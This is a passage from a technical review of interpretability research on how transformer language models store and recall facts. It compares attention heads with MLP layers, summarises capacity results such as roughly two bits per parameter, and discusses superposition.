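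| Last word of the prompt | Capitals head adds to "Paris" | Languages head adds to "French" |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| language | 1.0 | 4.7 |

With only these two candidates, the model would give the right one 97 percent each time.

It needs two heads because u · OVt doesn't depend on the last word. A single head that handled both relations would promote "Paris" and "French" in the same proportions after either word. Real attention-only models make this kind of mistake. If one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

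Some of the skip-trigrams in these models encode facts. After "Israel", the token "K" makes "nes" more likely, as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. These models have no MLP layers, so that fact can only be in the attention weights and the token vectors. But copying is much more common. In one small model of this kind, ten of the twelve heads mainly raised the probability of the tokens they attended to.

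In a full transformer, an early MLP layer may already have added a vector for "Paris" to the stream at the position of "France". A head that passes this vector on unchanged will raise "Paris" by the same 4.7 as the capitals head did, and deleting that head will do just as much harm.

To tell the two apart, researchers can compare what a head reads with what it writes. If "Paris" is already prominent in the residual stream at "France", the head is probably copying. If the head produces "Paris" from the token vector of "France" before any MLP layer has acted on it, the link is in the attention weights or the token vectors. In an intermediate case, an MLP layer adds information that identifies Paris, but the head has to convert it before the final scoring matrix can map it to "Paris".

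### How attention gets the answer out of the subject

In the more common prompt "The capital of France is", the last token doesn't mention capitals, so the model has to bring that information to "is" before an attention head at that position can use it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and found three steps.

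The model first gathers information about the subject at the subject's last token. To measure this, the researchers converted the stream at that token into token scores, took the top 50 tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that position reduced this share by about 88 percent, whereas doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

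Next, the relation reaches the last position. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to certain words, in windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60 percent. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation before it attends to the subject.

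Finally, attention extracts the answer. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position promoted the model's answer above every other token. MLP layers did this in only 31.3 percent.

Extraction could still be copying, so Geva and colleagues checked how highly the answer already ranked at the subject position. Its average rank there was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens, whereas it ranked first in the attention layer's output. They concluded that attention does more than pass the answer on. But a few cases with very low ranks can dominate an average. If the answer ranked first in nine cases out of ten and about 10,000th in the tenth, the average would also be about 1,000, and most extractions would be copies.

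The most direct evidence that attention stores facts comes from the weights. The researchers multiplied each head's value and output matrices by the token vectors on both sides, as in the France example, to find the ten tokens that each input token promotes most. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, some head had the answer in the top ten for one of the subject's tokens. With random lists, this would happen about 2 percent of the time for a layer with 25 heads and a subject of four tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 of the 1,200 heads, and the heads that came up most often each held hundreds of them.

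Some of these mappings may not be stored facts. If the subject were "Apple Watch" and the answer "Apple", a head could pass the test just by copying. A general rule could also produce many correct pairs. If the vector for each capital differs from its country's vector by roughly the same amount, one matrix could convert hundreds of countries into capitals without storing each pair separately. The facts would then be in the table of token vectors, which is separate from both the attention and MLP layers.

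Attention also depends on the earlier MLP layers. When Geva and colleagues gave the heads a version of the subject from an early layer, extraction fell by up to half. In more than 60 percent of extractions, they found no matching entry in the heads' weights. In those cases, at least, the MLP layers may have supplied the answer, and attention may only have selected it from everything those layers had written about the subject. Geva and colleagues concluded that facts are in both the MLP layers and the attention heads.

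### Putting attention and MLP neurons on one scale

Yu and Ananiadou (2023) compared attention and MLP layers directly in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They split each attention head into "attention neurons", units that resemble MLP neurons. Each one pairs a row of the value matrix with a column of the output matrix. The row computes a number from the residual stream, and the head multiplies the column by that number. A head in Llama-7B has 128 attention neurons. Unlike an MLP neuron, an attention neuron reads from other positions, weighted by the attention pattern.

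The score of a neuron that adds a vector v to the stream h is

score = ln p(answer | h + v) − ln p(answer | h)

where p is the probability the model would give the answer if it stopped at that point and converted the stream into a prediction. A neuron that raises this probability from 2 to 3 percent scores ln 1.5, or 0.41.

Yu and Ananiadou applied this to GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, using trivia questions with six kinds of answer. The table shows the summed scores of all the neurons in Llama-7B. The last column is attention's share of the two sums.

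| Kind of answer | Attention neurons | MLP neurons | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 6.7 | 2.5 | 73% |
| Countries | 6.9 | 3.6 | 66% |
| Months | 5.4 | 2.8 | 66% |
| Capitals | 5.5 | 5.1 | 52% |
| Colours | 4.0 | 4.9 | 45% |
| Numbers | 2.4 | 6.5 | 27% |

On this measure, attention contributes more than the MLP layers to naming a language and much less to naming a number. But a slightly different way of scoring could change these shares considerably, because each sum is a small difference between large amounts. For languages, the positive scores of MLP neurons add up to 77.4, and the negative scores cancel all but 2.5 of that.

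Removing heads gave clearer results. For each kind of answer, Yu and Ananiadou set the top 1 percent of heads to zero (7 heads in GPT-2 large and 10 in Llama-7B). The probability of the right answer fell by 53.3 and 48.2 percent respectively, while for unrelated kinds of answer it fell by only 9.5 and 8.7 percent. Languages, capitals and countries mostly depended on the same heads. One attention neuron in layer 23 of Llama-7B promotes words including "German", "Greek", "Dutch" and "Netherlands". So the heads specialise in a subject area such as geography, and the experiment gives no sign that they specialise in single facts.

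The score measures only how much a neuron moves the residual stream directly towards the answer. If an early MLP neuron identifies the country and a late head turns that into a language, the score includes only the head's contribution. Yu and Ananiadou therefore also looked for "query neurons", which activate the high-scoring neurons. Those that activate high-scoring attention neurons were mainly in the early and middle MLP layers. Switching off 1,000 of them per question lowered the probability of the right answer by about 95 percent in both models, compared with 1.1 percent for 1,000 random neurons.

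This fits the view that late attention heads depend on information retrieved by early MLP layers. Attention weights could still store facts, because a head that maps France to French needs input that identifies the subject as France. The high-scoring MLP neurons also depend on attention, since they got most of their input from attention layers in the middle and later parts of the model.

### Circuits instead of places

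Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for knowledge across the whole model rather than in one place. They treated the model as a network of attention heads and MLP layers and tested every connection. They removed a connection if setting it to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer by less than a threshold. The remaining connections formed the knowledge circuit for the relation being tested.

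In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, circuits with less than 10 percent of the connections kept most of the model's performance. On the facts used to build them, these circuits ranked the right answer in the top ten 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 98 percent for the full model. On the separate test facts, random circuits of the same size never ranked the right answer in the top ten.

Some circuits did better than the full model on new facts. For the languages of countries, the correct answer ranked in the top ten 16 percent of the time with the full model and 75 percent of the time with the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model had been interfering. But the top-ten test is lenient, because a circuit that promoted ten widely spoken languages for every country would also do well, even if it held little information about any particular country.

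The main example is the prompt "The official language of France is". In layer 14, one head reads the word "language" and writes related words to the last position. Another head in the same layer reads "France", and its output already favours "French". After the MLP in layer 17 combines these contributions, "French" becomes the top prediction, and later heads strengthen it.

Yao and colleagues think the second head extracts the answer, "French", from the subject's position. Other researchers had described heads like this one as moving "France" to the last position so that an MLP layer there could convert it into "French". Yao and colleagues disagree because "France" never becomes likely at the last position. It is still unclear whether the head's own matrices turn "France" into "French" or an earlier MLP layer has already done so.

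An editing experiment from the same paper shows that a head can produce the right answer just by forwarding it. The researchers used ROME, which changes only an MLP layer, to make the model name Intel as the maker of a product with "controller" in its name. Before the edit, a head in layer 15 read "controller" from the subject and wrote "controller" at the end of the prompt. After the edit, the same head wrote "Intel", with its weights unchanged. The new fact was in the MLP layer, and the head passed it on. Facts learned in training may take a different route, but forwarding is a possible explanation whenever a head produces the right answer.

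Attention can also fail when the information is available. When asked for Malaysia's currency, the model had built up both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" by the middle layers. One head then picked out "Malaysian", and the later layers couldn't correct the mistake. Here the model seems to have stored the fact but failed to recall it.

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) uses knowledge circuits to study hallucination, and describes work by others on how these circuits change during further training.

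### The exception in Qwen models

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and other pre-2024 models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated the experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered facts. The researchers first used causal tracing at the subject's last token. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect. In the smaller Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers had unusually large effects.

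A second test contradicted the first. The researchers restored the stream but held either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, in the layers where their effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration's benefit this removed.

| Model | Attention held | MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
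| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLP layers matter about ten times as much as attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and attention matters less there than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers argue that the test underestimates attention because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

They therefore set the output of either the attention or the MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token, five consecutive layers at a time, from every possible starting layer. Then they counted how many of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject, much as Geva and colleagues had done. A token also counted if its meaning was similar enough to that of a word from the Wikipedia paragraphs, as measured with another language model. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, related tokens became much rarer when the early MLP layers were zeroed. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models of similar size,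 they also became much rarer when the early attention layers were zeroed. The paper concludes that these models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

Early attention may instead be joining up the tokens of a name, as it seems to do for athletes in Pythia 2.8B. Blocking that step would remove related tokens no matter where the facts are stored. The researchers considered this explanation and repeated the causal tracing with 100 single-token subjects. Early attention stood out in the Qwen models again, so joining up names can't fully explain the tracing result. But they didn't repeat the knockout with these subjects. The knockout also uses zeros, so some of the damage may come from spoofing.

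Their other hypothesis was that something in the design of Qwen models causes the difference. None of the candidates fitted:

- **MLP width.** Qwen2.5-1.5B has wider MLP layers (8,960 neurons) than GPT-2 XL (6,400), but Llama-3.1-8B has wider ones still (14,336) and relies on them for recall.
- **Number of heads.** Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 336 heads in total, but Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920, more than any of the models that rely on MLP layers.
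- **Type of attention.** Llama and Qwen both use a version in which groups of heads share keys and values, and they give different results.
- **Vocabulary.** Llama-3.2-1B has nearly as many tokens as the Qwen models but behaves like GPT-2 XL.

The researchers suspect a combination of design and training. Results also varied within model families. In the knockout test, Llama-3.2-3B relied on early attention, while one DeepSeek model built on Qwen relied on both kinds of layer and another gave inconsistent results. It is therefore too early to call this a fixed property of Qwen, but the finding does show that results from GPT-2 don't automatically apply to newer models.

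### Removing attention and watching what the model forgets

Several researchers have removed parts of attention to test whether a model loses what it has memorised. Two of these studies measure verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces training text word for word. Another measures whether a model reveals names from private records. Neither is the same as recalling a fact such as the capital of France, which appears in many different training sentences and which the model can give in answer to many different questions.

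Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, bypassed attention in one layer at a time by making each position attend only to itself. The value and output matrices were still applied, but only to the position's own residual stream. The models were two sizes of GPT-Neo and four of Pythia, with up to 12 billion parameters. For each family, the researchers collected 15,000 passages that the models had memorised.

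Bypassing a layer in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B greatly reduced the number of passages the model recited exactly, but changed its scores on most benchmarks little. Bypassing an early layer severely damaged both recitation and benchmark performance, and the model often produced gibberish. Menta and colleagues attribute this partly to depth, since a disturbance in an early layer passes through all the later ones and can grow. Larger models kept more of their memorised passages.

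The researchers conclude that memorisation stems mainly from attention in the deeper layers. But their experiment changes only where the heads read, and leaves every attention weight intact. It shows that reciting a passage requires late layers to read earlier positions. We would expect this if attention only carried information between positions, and equally if the value and output matrices stored the facts. If those matrices turned "France" into "Paris", they would also fail in this experiment, because at the last position they would receive "is" instead of "France". The researchers also didn't try bypassing MLP layers, so there is no comparison between the effects of attention and MLPs.

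Removing a whole attention head also removes its attention weights. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained an on-off switch for every head in three models. The training rewarded switching heads off as long as the loss on Wikipedia text didn't rise. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The training never used these memorised passages.

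| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200, chosen by training | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200, at random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024, chosen by training | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024, at random | 18.30 | 4,326 |

After researchers removed 61 percent of GPT-2 XL's attention heads, the model lost 91.5 percent of its memorised passages but became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text. Part of that improvement probably comes from using the same kind of text to choose which heads to remove. When the researchers instead chose heads by testing how well the model predicted the last word of a passage, they could remove fewer heads, and the model lost fewer of its memorised passages.

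A small loss of accuracy on each token could explain the large drop in recitation. To recite a passage, the model has to get 32 tokens right in a row. If its accuracy on each token fell from nearly 100 to 92.6 percent, it would complete about 8.5 percent of the passages (0.926³²), which matches GPT-2 XL's result. So the pruned model may still predict most of each passage correctly. A decline of that size would barely affect its recall of a one-word fact.

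Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also found that, before pruning, attention heads in GPT-2 XL put almost all of their attention on a single position 1.76 times as often on memorised passages as on others, and different heads tended to pick the same position. The top token's score was 7.7 higher than the runner-up's on memorised passages and 2.0 higher on others. Pruning cut the gap on memorised passages to 3.9 but barely changed the gap on others, which fell to 1.8.

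These patterns suggest that many heads together pick out the cue for the next word. The word itself could come from the heads' value and output matrices or from MLP layers that respond to the cue. The researchers didn't test the MLP layers, which they say may also hold memorised text.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, compared attention with MLP neurons. They trained existing models further on 5,000 records that contained personal details, and trained a second version on the same records with the names replaced. To find neurons that responded to the real names, they scored each neuron by how much it pushed the first version's representation of a record away from the second's, and whether it did so more with the real name than with a placeholder.

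They then deleted the same number of neurons from attention only, from the MLP layers only, or from both. To test each pruned model, they hid a name in each of 301 records and had the model rank 50 candidates. Random guessing would put the right name first 2 percent of the time. The last column shows perplexity on new text as a multiple of its value before pruning.

| Model | Neurons deleted | Right name first | Perplexity |
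|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 12.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,000 MLP | 5.7% | 1.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,000 attention | 3.0% | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,000 of either kind | 5.3% | 1.10 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 49.2% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,600 MLP | 11.6% | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,600 attention | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,600 of either kind | 9.6% | 0.81 |

The Mistral-7B results are more informative, since deleting attention neurons did a lot of general damage to Llama-3.2-1B. In Mistral-7B, deleting either attention or MLP neurons hid the names, though deleting MLP neurons worked somewhat better. When Shaaban and Elmahallawy ranked both kinds together, 51 percent of the neurons they deleted were in attention layers, although those layers contain only 22 percent of all neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 37 and 20 percent. Attention neurons are therefore overrepresented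 among those that respond to private names.

The same budget of 3,600 neurons is 2.7 percent of Mistral-7B's attention neurons but only 0.8 percent of its MLP neurons. Deleting the MLP neurons hid the names better, even though it removed a smaller share of the layers.

An attention neuron that passes a name along would respond to it as strongly as one that stores it, and deleting either would hide the name. The same is true of an MLP neuron that responds to a name and helps a later layer use it. The models also learned the names in a short period of extra training, through small additions to selected weight matrices, which may put the names in different places from facts learned over the whole of pretraining. The location of the deleted neurons also varied with the type of record. In Mistral-7B, 57 percent of them were in the first half of the model for a collection of synthetic texts, while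 78 percent were in the second half for court cases.

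## How many facts can MLP and attention weights hold?

It is hard to tell whether an attention head in a trained model stores a name or only passes it on. Researchers can more easily work out how many facts each kind of weight *could* hold, using mathematics and small models trained only on invented facts.

### Why F facts take about F log F parameters

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia et al., 2025) defines a fact set as a map from a list of keys to a list of values. For example, a fact set for capitals maps France to Paris and the USA to Washington. Every key and value is a vector. A layer stores the fact set if, for each key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value. Language models compute their most likely token in the same way.

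To have enough capacity, a layer must be able to store *every* possible fact set on those vectors, given suitable weights. This includes false sets, such as one in which Washington is the capital of France. If the layer only had to store the true set, a designer could build the right answers into the architecture and need no weights at all.

If each of F keys is assigned one of V values, there are V^F possible fact sets. Weights that take up B bits have at most 2^B settings, and each setting gives only one answer per key. To be able to store any of the fact sets, the weights therefore need at least F × log₂ V bits. The capitals of 195 countries take about 7.6 bits each, or about 1,500 bits in total. A million facts with a million possible answers take about 20 bits each, or about 20 million bits in total. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and there are as many values as keys,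 the number of parameters has to grow at least as fast as F log F.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how close trained models come to this limit. For their main experiment, they invented up to 10 million people and gave each one a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Storing which of 300 universities a person attended takes 8.2 bits, storing which of 263 employers they work for takes 8.0, and storing all six attributes takes 47.6, not counting the name. They turned these records into short biographies with varied wording and trained models from scratch only on these biographies.

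The number of stored bits is calculated from the model's loss on the names and attributes, so partial knowledge counts. A model that gives a person's full set of attributes a probability of 1 is credited with all 47.6 bits for them, and one that gives them a probability of one-eighth is credited with three bits fewer.

GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. None exceeded 2.3 bits. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did not change the capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

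Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models. With 32 experts, a model used 8.8 percent of its parameters on each token, yet its capacity per parameter was lower by a factor of only 1.3. So a model can store facts in nearly all of its weights while using few of them on each token.

Later work has revised the 2-bit figure upwards. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues that separated memorisation from generalisation and put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Both figures apply under favourable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

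### Models without MLP layers

Models can learn facts about these people without any MLP layers, so other weights must be able to store facts too. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some GPT-2 models with MLP layers a quarter of the usual size and others with none. After 1,000 exposures, both kinds still stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, shrinking the MLP layers made almost no difference, but removing them reduced the bits stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

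These are rates per parameter, so a model that loses its MLP layers still loses most of its total capacity. The earlier counts of 4d² attention parameters and 8d² MLP parameters per block give these totals:

| Exposures | Bits per block, with MLP layer | Bits per block, without |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24d² | 8d² |
| 100 | 12d² | less than 2.7d² |

The experiment is strong evidence that attention weights can store facts, since the only other place to store them in these models was the token vectors. It doesn't show where facts are stored in a model with both attention and MLP layers. Training may favour the MLP layers when they are available, because the results at 100 exposures suggest that facts rarely seen in training, such as most facts about minor poets, are easier to learn with an MLP layer.

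The type of MLP layer also matters. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 models stored up to 1.3 times as much per parameter as Llama- and Mistral-style models. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap to the latter's gated MLP layers, which are less stable to train. After 1,000 exposures, the gap had almost disappeared.

### How one matrix can hold thousands of facts

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) explain how either kind of weight could store so much. They start with a single matrix that adds up one term per fact:

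W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_F e_Fᵀ

Here eᵢ is the key of fact i and uᵢ is its answer, both of length 1. A ROME edit adds a term of much the same kind. When the matrix receives the key eⱼ, it returns

Weⱼ = uⱼ + the sum of (eᵢ · eⱼ)uᵢ over all other facts i

The first part is the right answer and the rest is noise. There would be no noise if the keys were all at right angles to each other, but a space of d dimensions fits only d such keys. Random keys are nearly at right angles, and there can be many more than d of them.

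Suppose the vectors are random, d is 1,000 and the matrix holds 10,000 facts. The right answer scores about 1, and each wrong answer scores about 0, give or take 0.1. The right answer then outscores any given wrong answer by about 1, with a typical error of 0.15. Even across 100 million pairs of right and wrong answers, the matrix should get every fact right. With 100,000 facts, the noise would be about three times as large, and some wrong answer would usually outscore the right one.

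This matrix stores 10,000 facts of 13.3 bits each in a million parameters, or 0.13 bits per parameter, far below what trained models achieve. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), such a sum is theoretically guaranteed to store F facts when d² is much larger than F(log F)⁴. When Nichani and colleagues trained the matrix instead of building it as a sum, d² had to grow only in proportion to F log F. They proved a similar result for an MLP layer with m neurons, whose capacity grows with m × d, and so with its number of parameters.

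### The same facts in attention or in the MLP layer

Nichani and colleagues then designed two one-layer transformers for the same task. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", placed among meaningless tokens. In both designs, the query and key matrices make the heads attend only to the subject and the relation.

In the first design, the value and output matrices store the facts. The heads that read "France" write the sum of all answers about France, such as "Paris", "French" and "euro". The heads that read "capital" write the sum of all capitals. "Paris" is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. In the second design, the heads copy the vectors for "France" and "capital" unchanged, and the MLP layer maps their sum to "Paris".

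With S subjects and R relations there are S × R facts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the designs need the following:

- Both need heads with a combined width of at least S + R, so that they can pick out the right tokens.
- The attention design also needs a stream at least as wide as the number of relations and the number of different answers to any one relation, because it has to hold all those answers at once.
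- The MLP design needs m × d to be at least S × R.

A design proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Nichani and colleagues therefore trained small one-layer transformers of many shapes and counted how many facts each could learn with at least 99 percent accuracy. The number grew in proportion to the *total* number of parameters. For a set of 1,024 facts, they could exchange MLP parameters for attention parameters and keep accuracy close to 100 percent, as long as the model had enough attention parameters to find the subject and relation. Together with the results for models without MLP layers, this is strong evidence that attention can store facts. It is not yet known whether large language models use these designs.

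When a model can't store every fact, it should leave out the rarest ones, because storing common facts reduces its loss most. If the frequency of facts falls off as a power law with exponent 1.5, quadrupling the available bits at best halves the remaining loss. A simplified attention model first learned what kind of answer each relation takes, so it would answer a question about France's capital with a random capital. It started to use the subject, France, only later. Nichani and colleagues compare the intermediate stage to hallucination.

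### Writing an MLP layer by hand

Nichani's construction for MLP layers needs many more parameters than a trained MLP does. Dugan and colleagues reduced the number by a factor of 5 to 150 with a two-part design. The encoder, a small MLP, maps each key to a compressed version of its answer, and a linear decoder expands that to full width.

They also found that the best output for a fact is not always the answer's own vector. Suppose the right answer has the vector (1, 0) and a wrong answer has (2, 0). If the layer outputs (1, 0), the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one scores 2. If it outputs (−1, 0), they score −1 and −2, so the right answer has the higher score. How well the answer vectors can be told apart in this way predicted how large an MLP layer had to be to store the facts, for both constructed and trained layers.

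The simplest recipe comes from July 2026. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use a gated layer without the Swish function, so a neuron's activation on an input x is (a · x)(g · x). The recipe has two steps and no training:

1. Choose the input vectors a and g of every neuron at random.
2. For each neuron, multiply every fact's answer vector by the neuron's activation on that fact's key. Add up the results to get the neuron's output vector.

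When the layer receives a query x, each stored answer appears in the output with a weight close to (k · x)², where k is that fact's key. The matching key gets a weight of about 1. A key with a cosine of 0.03 to the query gets only 0.0009, although random variation between neurons adds some noise. The smallest lead of a right answer over a wrong one, called the margin, is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (m × d))

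where C is a constant. The margin is positive as long as m × d is large enough compared with F log F, so the recipe reaches the best possible rate. This holds for keys and answers spread evenly in all directions. The vectors in real language models are more clustered, which lowers the capacity.

A version that fits the output vectors by least squares needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than Nichani's construction, but trained layers still do better. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, puts the remaining gap between constructed and trained layers at a factor of 6 to 10. Training therefore uses the weights in some way that the theory doesn't yet capture.

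### What a transformer needs from such a layer

Inside a transformer, an MLP layer never receives an exact key, because attention always puts a little weight on irrelevant tokens. Garcia and colleagues tested how much this matters by training an attention-only block on a task with one key among junk tokens. They then froze the block and inserted MLP layers of different widths that they had already trained to store the facts. A layer with a small positive margin could answer every exact key correctly and still fail in the transformer. Accuracy became high only once the margin was well above zero.

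In theory, the constructed layers work only if the error in the query stays below about √(d/(F log F)). Raising the number of facts from 10,000 to 100,000 at the same width therefore cuts the tolerable error by a factor of 3.5. Dugan and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off between how many facts a layer stores and how easily a transformer can use them. When the error is small enough, the whole block also achieves the best rate. In these tests, the least-squares version came within a factor of 3 of trained MLP layers.

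Constructed layers also make it possible to edit facts by replacing the whole MLP layer. In one-layer transformers, Dugan and colleagues swapped in a layer with new facts. The model gave the new answers, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3 percent. When Garcia and colleagues changed 10 percent of the facts, swapping the layer gave a nearly perfect editing score, while earlier methods scored as low as about 30 percent. Swapping works in these models because the researchers put all the facts in one layer and used it for nothing else. The MLP layers of a large language model do much more than store facts, and nobody has built replacements for them.

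### A neuron is not a slot for one fact

Each neuron in Gemma 3 27B has three vectors of length 5,376, or 16,128 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a neuron could hold about 32,000 bits. That is enough to store the attributes of nearly 680 of the people invented by Allen-Zhu and Li, or more than 4,000 facts that each take as many bits as a country's capital. All 1.33 million neurons together could hold about 43 billion bits.

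Real models can't use all of this capacity for facts, because they also use it for grammar, style and reasoning. Even so, using one neuron per fact would be wasteful. A model would use 16,128 parameters to store a capital city when about four are enough.

In Garcia's recipe, every neuron's output vector is a sum over all the facts, and every fact depends on all the neurons, so the budget also doesn't mean that each neuron holds 4,000 particular facts. Deleting a random tenth of the neurons leaves the same kind of layer the recipe would have built with that many fewer. The noise grows by about 5 percent relative to the right answer, and no fact is lost if the margins were wide enough.

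Such a layer could also tolerate per-token ablation. Each activation is the product of two random numbers, so a few are much stronger than the rest. If those numbers are normally distributed, the strongest 21 percent of neurons supply about 86 percent of the right answer's score. Switching off the others also removes some of the noise, so the right answer keeps about 93 percent of its lead relative to the noise. Gemma 3 27B happens to need a similar share of its neurons on each token. A model can therefore tolerate this kind of ablation even if none of its neurons serves a single function.

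An even more extreme case appears in *computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, where two neurons recognise any number of famous names. One way to do this is to give each first name a number and the matching last name its negative:

| Name | Sum | Famous? |
|---|---|---|
| Michael (1) Jordan (−1) | 0 | Yes |
| Babe (2) Ruth (−2) | 0 | Yes |
| Michael (1) Ruth (−2) | −1 | No |

One neuron fires when the sum is positive and the other when it is negative. If neither fires, the full name is famous. The trick fails when two famous people share a name, as Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps do. It also doesn't get around the counting argument, because each name needs its own number. The facts are stored in those numbers, and the neuron count doesn't limit how many facts there can be.

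### Can a model know more facts than it has neurons without superposition?

A model that stores more facts than it has neurons seems to need superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and many interpretability researchers have since accepted it. The August 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread study of a one-layer transformer assumes that models use superposition to fit in more circuits and that each neuron contributes to several features.

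Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts half of this. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, even in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. There are four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, 1.33 million neurons write to a stream of width 5,376, or about 248 neurons per dimension.
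- Correcting the noise would probably cost more than it gained.
- VPD, a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into components, finds fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

The last reason depends on whether VPD finds all the components, since a method that missed some would also give a low count.

Linsefors also raises an objection about facts and neurons. Nichani's attention design suggests one way to address it, because neurons could add up answers as its heads do. With one neuron for each of 200 countries and one for each of 20 relations, 220 neurons could hold 4,000 facts, and each neuron would respond to only one country or relation. All the overlap would be in the residual stream, because every neuron's output vector would be a mixture of many answers.

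Several findings fit this picture. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, which came partly from the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to people, but 99 to 100 percent did after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same.

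A well-known toy model that appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons is also weaker evidence than it seemed. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's gain to an unintended mixing of the inputs. The gain vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

In theory, however, superposition can represent many more features than there are neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough for a linear readout to recover each feature. With k fixed, going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the number of neurons needed. But ten times as many active features take about a hundred times as many neurons, so superposition saves neurons only when few features are active. The result also applies to representing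 features, as the residual stream does, whereas MLP neurons have to compute new ones, and noise can do more harm there.

The invented biographies are a harder test for Linsefors's view. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one model on biographies of ten million people. The data came to about 1.7 bits per parameter, and their results suggest that a model learns nearly everything up to 1.8 bits per parameter. The model had 20 layers of 4,096 neurons, or one neuron for about every 120 people, so it can't have had a separate neuron for each person. It also can't have recalled people's attributes by adding up separate effects of their first, middle and last names, because the attributes were random and there were fewer than 2,000 such names. Unless attention stored most of the facts, many neurons must have responded to arbitrary groups of people.

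Whether that counts as superposition depends on how we define a feature. If each person is a feature, the model had far more features than neurons. If a feature is whatever makes a neuron fire, an arbitrary group of 1,000 people is one feature, though it could hardly be described except by listing their names. Real people are easier to group, since someone born in Lyon probably speaks French and is more likely than most to have studied in France. A model trained on real text can use such regularities to store many facts in neurons that people can interpret, and may need arbitrary groups only for facts that don't fit the regularities.

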